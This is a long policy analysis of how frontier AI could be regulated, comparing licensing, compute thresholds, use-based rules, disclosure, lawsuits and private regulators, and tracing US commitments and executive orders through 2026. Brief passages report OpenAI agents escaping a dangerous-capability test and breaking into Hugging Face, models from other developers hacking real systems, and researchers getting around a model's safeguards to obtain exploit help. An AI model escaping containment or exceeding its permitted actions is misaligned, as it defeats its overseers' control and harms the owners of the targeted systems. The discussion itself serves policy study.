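Most of the plans would have placed few restrictions on products the developers already sold. Google asked that new rules not hamper Search, Gmail, Maps and Translate, according to the trade publication CMSWire. OpenAI exempted existing systems, and Anthropic set its registration threshold higher than any existing model would have reached. An innocent explanation is that these companies believed the gravest dangers were still to come, but they also gave up little at the time by supporting regulation.

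Microsoft had the clearest commercial stake in the licensing rules it proposed. It had built the Iowa data centre, with more than 10,000 advanced chips, where OpenAI developed GPT-4, and it would have been among the first to qualify for a licence. It wrote that smaller operators could also qualify and that developers could build their own facilities. Both were possible, but a company that already ran secure data centres would have found either much easier. But Microsoft was also offering to investigate its own customers, and its most important AI partner, OpenAI, would have needed permission both to train and to release its models.

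Google opposed licensing, though it could easily have afforded a licence. Its position does not fit well with the view that large developers wanted licences in order to shut out competitors. Google's interests can also explain its opposition, because it used AI in dozens of products that a general regulator might oversee. But if a company's interests can explain either position, the fact that they fit the one it took is weak evidence about its motives.

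Rules on how AI is used would not restrict IBM's models themselves and would put many of the duties on its business customers, though the liability Krishna supported would have exposed the company to lawsuits. Meta earned its money from advertising, so a free model cost it few sales and made it harder for rivals to charge for theirs. The Llama 2 licence limited this openness by requiring any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which affected only a handful of its largest competitors. Axios (2024) observed that Microsoft and OpenAI, whose systems were largely closed, had led much of the conversation in Washington. A duty on all developers to monitor models after release would fall hardest on a company that gives the weights away.

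Some requests had little to do with public safety. Google wanted copyright rules that allowed fair use and a legal framework for training on personal data that models pick up from the open web. Anthropic suggested new laws that might give the developer or the user ownership of a model's output.

Both companies also asked for clearer antitrust rules so that competitors could cooperate on safety. Public and private interests are harder to separate in this request. If two developers agree to delay a risky model, neither has to rush for fear that the other will, but they have also agreed to restrict supply, which antitrust law exists to prevent. In July, before any such clarification had arrived, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work.

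## Licences, use-based rules and lawsuits compared

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers. A licensing law would aim to keep a model that dangerous off the market. Use-based regulation would place duties on whoever applies AI to something risky. Under a registration law, the government would know that the model existed, and a liability law would let the hospital sue the developer afterwards. These designs differ mostly in when they apply and in how much officials must know about a model before they can act.

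### How a licence would work

Governments already license airlines, power stations, drugs and banks. For AI, Anderljung and colleagues distinguish a licence to develop a model from a licence to deploy it. A law could require both for models whose training runs are above a certain size.

The developer applies for a development licence before the training run starts. It might have to show that it can protect the weights from theft, that it keeps a register of risks and incidents, and that it has assessed the dangers of this run. Control this early is unusual but not new. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and admit inspectors.

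Training can take months, and developers commonly save copies of a model along the way. Anderljung and colleagues suggest testing these copies, so that the developer finds a dangerous ability before further training strengthens it. When training ends, the developer has to test the model again to find out what harm it could help somebody do and how reliably it does what its developer and users intend. An ability counts as dangerous only if it significantly increases the risk of harm compared with a world without the model, so weapon instructions that anyone can easily find elsewhere would not count.

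Outside experts then check the developer's work. They need enough time, money and access to test the model under realistic conditions, because a shallow audit gives false assurance. Anderljung and colleagues cite a survey of 51 experts in which 98 percent at least somewhat agreed that leading developers should have outsiders audit and attack their models.

The results determine what the developer may do next. Anderljung and colleagues sketched a scale with four levels, which a licensing body could apply like this:

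| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| Severe risk very unlikely, even if users later improve the model | Licence without special conditions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | Licence with close monitoring and limits on who may hold the weights, perhaps for 12 months |
| Severe risk in some uses | Licence with safeguards, such as identity checks on customers and limits on fine-tuning |
| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reliably control | Refusal, after which the developer secures or deletes the weights |

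One example is a personal assistant that can help design vaccines but, without strong safeguards, could also predict which pathogens would escape vaccine immunity. The regulator would license it with safeguards. If users later discovered a new ability, the developer would repeat the assessment, and the regulator could tighten the conditions or withdraw the licence. The developer would then cut off access, provided the model still ran only on computers the developer controlled.

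A regulator can do none of this without agreed standards, or without knowing who is training what. Anderljung and colleagues therefore make licensing only one part of a system with three building blocks. The first is standard-setting, in which developers try out safety practices and a wider group of researchers, ethicists and consumer representatives turns the successful ones into standards. Governments can speed this up by funding research on tests and by demanding tested systems when they buy AI. The second is visibility for regulators, which comes from company reports, audits and legal protection for whistleblowers. The regulator would have to guard this information, since a description of a dangerous model is useful to spies. The third is compliance, with measures that range from voluntary certificates, through fines and the public naming of offenders, to licences.

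Anderljung and colleagues thought governments could start work on standards and visibility immediately. They wanted licences only for activities where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and milder measures looked inadequate. They warned that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the risk justified.

The standard that applicants must meet is the hardest part of a licensing regime to write. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules, such as a named test protocol, with broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure. Specific rules make it clear what developers must do, but they date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles last longer but cost more to enforce. The paper recommends starting mainly with principles, under close supervision, and adding rules as knowledge improves. This is sensible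 for continuing supervision, where the regulator and the developer can settle details as they go. It is harder on a licence applicant, who may spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run without knowing what will satisfy the regulator.

### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

A licensing law also has to say which models need a licence. Altman preferred a list of dangerous capabilities to a compute threshold, and told the Senate Judiciary Committee in May 2023 that such a list would be "harder to do, but I think more accurate". Congress would have to keep changing a compute threshold, and lower it as developers found more efficient algorithms. But a capability threshold, though it can trigger a licence to deploy a model, is little use for deciding who needs a licence to train one, because nobody can test a model before it exists.

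Training compute, by contrast, is easy to estimate in advance:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the words or word fragments it learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

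6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That is above the 10²⁵ threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, as Schuett and colleagues explain, but they do not need permission to release them. The same model is below the 10²⁶ threshold at which Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report to the government. Meta would have needed to train it on about 41 trillion tokens to reach that threshold.

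Neither line is a natural boundary, and both soon became less meaningful because training got cheaper. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model with 671 billion parameters that uses only 37 billion of them for each token.

| | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | EU line (10²⁵) | 2023 US line (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 405B** | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
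| **DeepSeek-V3** | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |

DeepSeek reported that V3 beat the Meta model on most of the benchmarks it tested, using less than a tenth of the training compute. If algorithms double in efficiency every year, the rate Amodei gave the Senate, a developer that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2023 could get the same result with 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2026.

A fixed compute threshold may miss a dangerous model that was trained efficiently, and it can also cover too many ordinary models as developers spend more on training. Kumar and Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Most of those would no longer be at the frontier.

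Computation spent after the main training run is another problem for training thresholds. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that further training by trial and error had raised V3's score on a difficult American school mathematics contest from 15.6 to 71 percent. The company later put the cost of the additional training behind its R1 models at about $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for V3. Developers can also run a finished model for longer on each answer, and that computation does not count as training compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that a rapid shift towards computation at the time of use would derail the approach of governing AI by training thresholds.

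Legislators can fix some of these problems. California's 2025 law counts later fine-tuning towards its threshold, and Anthropic's 2026 framework combines compute with a developer's revenue or research spending. Neither measures how much computation customers use when they run the model. Compute remains a reasonable way to choose which developers to question, as Heim and Koessler argued, but by 2026 it was a poor guide to which models were dangerous.

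### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley announced the most prominent American licensing proposal, the two-page *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), on 8 September 2023. An independent oversight body would license companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, control its data and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants and share enforcement with state attorneys general, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules.

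Besides its liability rules and export controls, the framework would have required developers to disclose information about training data and accuracy, and given people a right to human review of some decisions. According to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, Blumenthal told colleagues who thought existing law was enough that nobody thinks the country's rules for airlines and medicines make rules for cars and medical devices unnecessary.

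The senators went further than Altman by naming GPT-4, since he had told Hirono that licensing was not for the capabilities of existing models. But they did not define "sophisticated", set a threshold or say what a model had to do to pass. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that somebody would have to settle such definitions before an agency could license anyone. *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (Inside Privacy, 2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" ready by the end of the year. Congress never passed a law based on the framework.

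In September 2025, the same senators introduced a narrower bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would require anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and to hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that deployed a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could receive an alarming report and still release the model. The bill mentions licensing only as one of the subjects on which the department would have to send Congress recommendations within 360 days.

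The bill is closer to compulsory inspection than to a licence, and it suits legislators who want evidence before they decide on stricter rules. It would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it. But the department could change the 10²⁶ threshold only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving the new definition, which is a slow way to keep up with advances in algorithms. In June 2026, Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, still showed no action on the bill since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee. The Hoover Institution notes that the president's executive order of that month expressly ruled out any reading that would authorise compulsory licensing.

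### The case against licensing

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), Princeton University computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan compare licensing to the control of nuclear weapons and reject it for AI. They think that governments could not enforce licensing, that it would strengthen the companies already in the lead, and that relying on a few approved models would expose everyone to the same security flaws.

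The complaints that licensing is hard to enforce and that it shuts out competitors can both be right if small American companies obey the law and foreign ones ignore it. DeepSeek published V3's weights for anyone to download, and no American licence could have prevented it. A defender of licensing can answer that even an imperfectly enforced law would limit how many people have a dangerous model and give society time to prepare before imitators catch up. That answer is persuasive if the leading developers are well ahead, but much less so if a foreign company can publish a similar model within months.

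Several Stanford scholars raised more practical doubts. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha and colleagues, 2024) assessed disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and found that all four could fail to serve the values behind them. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a short version of their argument, warns that a new "super-regulator" would overlap with existing agencies, and that no definition of a dangerous capability is self-evident or value-neutral. Licensing would need an agency, eligibility criteria and tests, which would take months or years to establish.

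The delay in building an agency looks less important in hindsight. If that had taken three years, the agency would have opened in 2026, about when frontier models became capable of attacking real systems. The problem of definition seems to have remained more important, since Anthropic still relies on developers' size.

An AI model is also not much like a medicine, the product Marcus used as his comparison. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, find several places where the analogy fits badly. A drug is a fixed substance, while a model changes whenever somebody fine-tunes it or connects it to a new tool. Drug regulators can estimate the chance of a side effect from a trial, but for many harms from AI nobody can assign a probability. These objections count more against copying the Food and Drug Administration's procedure than against the general idea of asking for evidence before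 release.

Others thought licensing the most capable models was not enough. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* calls a licence insufficient for overseeing language models, especially if it applies only above a certain scale. But most advocates of licensing also wanted other rules. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework, for example, had four parts besides licensing.

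### Open models

Licensing would affect open models most, because many of its tools work only if the developer keeps control of the model. A developer that has published its weights cannot check users' identities, prevent fine-tuning or switch the model off. The scale that Anderljung and colleagues proposed would allow free publication only if severe risk was found to be very unlikely. An uncertain finding might delay publication by a year, and a dangerous model would stay closed. The 2025 Senate bill avoids some of this difficulty. It counts open release as deployment, so a developer could publish its weights, but only after joining the testing programme.

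Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, gave Anderljung and colleagues feedback on their ideas, and in July 2023 he published a long reply, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee it of a computer or a pen. A regulator that demanded this guarantee would have to keep the full model from the public. Governments and a few large companies would still have it, while everyone else would use restricted products. Howard thought this concentration of power was more dangerous than wide access, and he preferred to regulate applications.

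His argument identifies a real drawback, though it is partly about how high to set the standard for a licence. Anderljung and colleagues did not require developers to guarantee that a model was harmless, and their scale leaves ordinary models unrestricted. Power was already concentrated because few companies could afford a frontier training run, and a licence would at least give the public some control over them. But companies such as Meta had begun to publish powerful models, and a strict licence could close the main route for outsiders to obtain them.

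Open models also help safety research, because outsiders can examine and alter them. *Preliminary Thoughts on AI Safety Regulation* (2024), a personal blog post, credits open-source work with most of the recent progress in AI safety and calls prior approval "massively onerous", although it favours independent audits of frontier laboratories. The post does not measure that progress, but much research on how models work requires access to their weights. A licensing law could preserve some of this research by giving approved researchers access to closed models, but the regulator or the developer would then decide who counted as a researcher.

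### Rules on uses

A use-based law starts with a list of AI uses, sorted by risk. An employer that wanted to screen job applicants with AI, for example, would have to test the system for bias, record the results and tell applicants that they were dealing with a machine. The regulator that already supervises hiring would enforce these duties. A comedian who used the same model to write jokes would have no duties. Officials would not have to guess what a model might do in every setting, and developers could publish weights freely. Montgomery recommended this approach, "precision regulation", on behalf of IBM.

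Hirono told Montgomery at the Senate Judiciary Committee's May hearing that she did not see how a law based on use would distinguish between a funny joke and something "like an election fraud" when the same tool can produce both.

A statute can punish deceiving voters without punishing jokes, whatever tool the person used. But use-based rules place their duties on the user, and a fraudster will not file an impact assessment. In the hospital case, only the criminal applies the model to a dangerous purpose, so the developer has no duty to prevent the attack, even though it might have been able to. Hirono's objection is therefore strong for deliberate misuse but weak for lending, hiring and medicine, where the user is a business that a regulator can find.

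Legislators can regulate both what AI systems are able to do and how people use them. When Ossoff asked Altman whether the law should forbid a dangerous ability or only the harmful act, Altman said "both". The EU moved in that direction too. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated AI mainly by use, and Montgomery had praised the Act as consistent with her approach. The final version of 2024 keeps those rules and adds duties for the developers of general-purpose models.

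### Registration and disclosure

Registration requires less of developers than licensing does. A company tells the government about a large training run, and later about test results and accidents, but does not wait for permission. Under disclosure, the company gives similar information to customers or the public. In May 2023 Blumenthal suggested scorecards like the nutrition labels on food, which Altman called "a great idea". Blumenthal also mentioned that NIST already tested the accuracy of facial recognition systems.

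A label helps people who can act on it, such as a company comparing the error rates of two chatbots. It would not have protected the hospital, which never chose the attacker's model. In such cases, it is more useful to inform the government. Stanford HAI recommends that developers report harmful incidents and that outside auditors work under government oversight. Officials could then learn about risks and verify companies' claims without hiring many more experts. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta reported that their own models had hacked real systems. A legal duty to report such incidents would not have let the companies choose when to disclose them.

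However, reporting rules require competent people to read the reports, which a government can easily neglect. Stanford HAI notes that many of its worries about licensing, including the burden on smaller developers, also apply to registration, disclosure and audits.

### Lawsuits

Hawley asked the witnesses in May why Congress should not "just let people sue you". He distrusted agencies and proposed a federal right of action, a statute letting people harmed by generative AI sue in federal court, individually or as a class. He wanted it to cover harms such as false medical advice and false election information.

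Marcus replied that this would make many lawyers rich and would be too slow, since a case can take a decade or more. Hawley asked whether it would really be slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways it would. But Hawley added that the threat of a lawsuit works before any court has ruled. This is a good point, because a company that expects to pay for an accident in ten years has a reason to take care now.

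How much care developers take depends on what a plaintiff must prove under the statute. IBM favoured a standard of reasonable care, under which the hospital would have to show that the developer left out a precaution that a careful company would have taken. In 2023 there was hardly any settled practice by which to judge this. Under strict liability the hospital would only have to show that the model caused the damage, which is easier for victims but makes developers pay even when they did everything possible to prevent it. The statute would also have to divide responsibility. Altman told Durbin that users, and companies that build products on a model, share responsibility with its developer. If three other people had modified an open model, a court might struggle to decide whose product caused the harm.

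Liability and licensing can support each other. Judges could use the standards written for licences to decide what counts as reasonable care, and lawsuits could address harms that the licensing body had overlooked. But if a licence protected its holder from lawsuits, a weak regulator could leave victims with no remedy.

Hawley and Blumenthal began with a smaller step. Hawley had said in May that it "would be easy" to state that Section 230 does not apply to generative AI, and in June 2023 they introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. Section 230 protects online services from liability for other people's posts, but courts had not decided whether it also covered a chatbot's answer, which is assembled from other people's text. The bill would have removed that defence from any claim involving a service's use or provision of generative AI. It created no new right to sue, so a plaintiff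 would still have needed a claim under some other law, such as defamation. Its wording was broad enough to cover an ordinary website that used AI to summarise its users' posts.

In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Ted Cruz of Texas objected. In July 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal proposed another bill, which would let people sue over the use of their personal data and copyrighted works to train AI. Hawley's office announced it in *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* (2025). Courts can recognise this kind of injury fairly easily, since an author can point to a particular book. Under any of these bills, the hospital would still have trouble tracing an attack to a model, and the developer might still be unable to pay.

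### Licensed private regulators

Another design licenses the regulators instead of the models. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) developed an idea they had first published in 2019. They think legislatures and agencies lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while industry bodies have the skill but are not accountable to voters. They would therefore divide the work between government and licensed regulators. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and Hadfield, a law professor, also co-wrote "Frontier AI Regulation".

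The government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions at banks. Private firms compete to achieve it, and each has to persuade the government to license it as a regulator. AI companies and other businesses that use AI must buy regulation from one of the licensed firms. A firm might write rules and inspect its clients in the usual way, or build software that continuously samples a bank's transactions. The government audits the private regulators and can take away a licence if their clients miss the target. In Ball's scheme, by contrast, developers would choose whether to join, and those that did would receive protection from lawsuits.

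Competition should encourage private regulators to invent cheaper and better tests, which a civil service might never do. But the regulated companies are also the customers, and they may prefer a lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave high ratings to risky mortgage securities whose issuers paid their fees. Hadfield and Clark rely on government audits to prevent this, so the scheme works only if the government can tell a good private regulator from a bad one.

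The government can judge a private regulator by its results when failures are common. A bank handles millions of transactions, so a rise in fraud shows up within weeks. Catastrophes are too rare for this. Suppose, with invented figures, that the government wants each model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe to be no more than 1 in 1,000, and that a private regulator oversees ten models for ten years. If the regulator is careless and the true chance is 1 in 100, the probability that nothing goes wrong in those 100 model-years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. More than a third of regulators this lax would therefore have a perfect record, and the government might find out about the rest only through a disaster.

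Hadfield and Clark accept that their scheme will not suit every circumstance. It looks promising for fraud or discrimination in hiring. To use it against catastrophic risks, however, a government would have to judge how the private regulators test AI models instead of waiting for results. That would require much of the technical expertise that the scheme was supposed to let the government do without.

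## Voluntary commitments and executive action in place of a statute

Congress passed no general law on frontier AI safety in 2023 or the three years after. Presidents Biden and Trump relied on company promises and executive orders instead, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export control statute to force two models off the market.

### The eight promises of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House, where they made the same eight promises. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called the promises "an important first step". The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders test models for dangerous abilities, to share information about risks with one another and with governments, and to protect unreleased weights from theft. The other promises ranged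 from marking AI-generated images to using AI against cancer and climate change. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

The July commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies said they would keep to them until regulations on the same issues came into force.

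Four days later, at his subcommittee's July hearing, Blumenthal complained that the commitments were unspecific and unenforceable. Their vagueness makes them harder to enforce. The Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken public promise as deception, but it would be hard to prove in court that a company had broken a promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams".

One promise was to set up or join a body for sharing safety information. Four of the signatories founded the Frontier Model Forum within a week, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports on safety practice, some of which are meant to help companies carry out their voluntary commitments. Competitors can compare methods there, but the Forum has no legal power over members that ignore its advice or developers that never join.

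### Whether promises lead to law

The Biden administration presented the promises as a step towards binding rules. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* announced them together with plans for an executive order and bipartisan legislation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) likewise argued that binding rules would take time, and that until then the promises would provide some accountability and perhaps a framework for later government action. On this theory, companies try out a practice such as outside testing, and legislators then require whatever has worked.

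The opposite theory is that voluntary commitments reduce the pressure to pass a law. A busy legislator can point to the signed document and move on, while the company gets credit before it has changed anything. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, warn that a public promise can give the illusion of significant action. They also credit voluntary measures with letting companies try different methods and consider more than their legal risk.

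The events of 2023 give each theory some support. The promises did not satisfy Blumenthal and Hawley, who published their licensing framework in September, and in October Biden's executive order required some of the information sharing that companies had promised. But no statute followed. Most bills fail anyway, so nobody can say whether the promises made a law less likely, though it is easier to check whether the companies kept them.

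### What the companies could show

Wang and colleagues divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the promises' own wording. One question was whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They then searched the public documents of all 16 signatories up to 31 December 2024 and gave a point only where a company had itself published enough evidence. Two team members independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

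The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple, which had signed much later than the others, came last with 13.

| Promise | What public documents showed by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| **Test models for dangerous abilities** | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had covered every risk listed in the promise |
| **Share information about risks** | All 16 had joined a forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government |
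| **Protect unreleased weights** | Average score 17 percent, with 11 companies at zero |
| **Reward outsiders who report flaws** | Average score 34 percent, with eight companies at zero |
| **Mark AI-generated audio and images** | Average score 92 percent, though half the companies made no such models |
| **Report publicly on models** | All 16 described what their models could do |
| **Research risks to society** | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
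| **Apply AI to society's greatest challenges** | No company showed that it supported efforts to help citizens understand AI |

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. But a zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, and the company may still have kept its promise. Only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a detailed description of a security system can help thieves. Some signatories also develop few models of their own. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each documented two of the three security measures, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much risk.

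High scores can also mislead, because a company has commercial reasons to describe what its model can do whether or not it has promised to. Wang and colleagues did not compare the signatories with companies that had promised nothing, so they could not tell which practices the signatories would have adopted anyway. The safest conclusion is that, 17 months after the first companies signed, outsiders could confirm only about half of what the signatories had promised.

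The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, with an average score of 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. Membership earned most of them a point for sharing information about risks, which added only 3.3 percentage points to their scores. The Forum may have helped its members comply, but it is at least as likely that the largest developers, which had more safety staff and drew more public attention, were both more willing to join and better at documenting their work.

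The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is more recent evidence, and it shows a limit of the promises. OpenAI had the best score, and its agents escaped during a test of dangerous abilities, the kind of test the companies had promised to run. The 2023 text mainly covered what a company should do before releasing a model and included little that would keep a model contained during testing.

### Executive Order 14110

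Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required any company developing a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of its tests for dangerous abilities. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters.

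Biden based this duty on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to ensure industry could supply the military. One section lets the president demand information from companies to assess the country's industrial capacity, and the Commerce Department had long used it to survey industries that mattered to defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses to answer risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

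The section only let the government collect information, so the order could make a developer hand over an alarming test result but could not stop it from releasing the model. Opponents argued that Biden was stretching a law about military supply to cover a commercial technology. The Act also limits what confidential business information officials may publish, so most of what the government learned would have stayed secret. Companies may therefore have told officials more about the security of their model weights than Wang and colleagues could find in public sources.

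In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finalized the rule by 20 January 2025, when Trump returned to office and revoked the order, as he had promised during his campaign. Biden had signed the order less than fifteen months earlier. The voluntary commitments, which no president could revoke, remained formally in place.

### The June 2026 order

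By the spring of 2026, the Trump administration had its own reasons to examine models before release. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking abilities alarmed officials. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

Under the order, intelligence and security agencies develop a classified test of how well a model can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing.

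The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that such a scheme could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, if the definition is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The test also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a pathogen might never come under review. Biden's order had a separate, lower threshold for biological models.

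### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use. Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Before the launch, American and British government testers helped look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards.

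On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

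The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards that got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time.

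The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter quoted by 9to5Mac that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) writes that the models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days and argues that the government needs options between inaction and a shutdown.

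The legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute on exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. It lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to an article in the law and policy journal Just Security, the department often sends such letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that one of the two grounds cited in the letter to Anthropic was section 4817(b)(1), which deals with controls on emerging technologies.

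It is doubtful that the statute reaches this far. Under export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. But a person who uses Fable receives only its answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that the letter targeted the models and did not specify which of their answers would contain controlled information. The department has also previously said that potential access to technology does not by itself count as releasing it.

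No court decided the question during those 18 days. Another article in Just Security argues that courts would immediately frustrate any compulsory permit scheme without a plausible basis in statute. That may be true of a formal scheme, but a company that loses customers every day has good reason to negotiate before it sues. Checks within government were also weak. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

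### The Accord on Super Intelligence

The administration returned to voluntary commitments on September 29, when technology executives joined Trump at the White House to sign an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control for frontier models: the developer's own controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

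The Accord improves on the 2023 promises in one respect, because it soon acquired deadlines. On 3 December Trump's AI task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They agreed on dates for four goals of the Accord, which *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting Semafor, calls "nonbinding". The companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

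Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31, but they could not check a general commitment to empower a team. Wang and colleagues had recommended precise promises backed by evidence that the public can verify. The deadlines make the promises more precise, but the public may not see what the auditors find. The companies will also choose and pay their auditors, as issuers of mortgage securities paid the rating agencies before 2008.

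Both theories about promises also apply to the Accord. Signing it may prepare companies for compulsory audits, and *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. But Biden's officials also spoke of legislation when they announced the 2023 promises. In December 2026, more than three years later, companies were still promising to admit outside examiners, and no federal law required them to do so.

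### Licensing without a licensing law

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these measures already amount to a "de facto" licensing system (*The Many Open Questions*, Lawfare, October 2026). He gives the argument in more detail in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026). He says that no single step created a licensing regime, but that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it.

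His second example is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still under export controls, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said officials had requested this. Altman called it "bad news", since OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

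The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, had reached the same conclusion in June. A post on its site, *What Should Be Done* (2026), describes the June order as a compulsory preapproval regime in practice. Conner's argument is harder to dismiss as partisan when people with such different politics agree.

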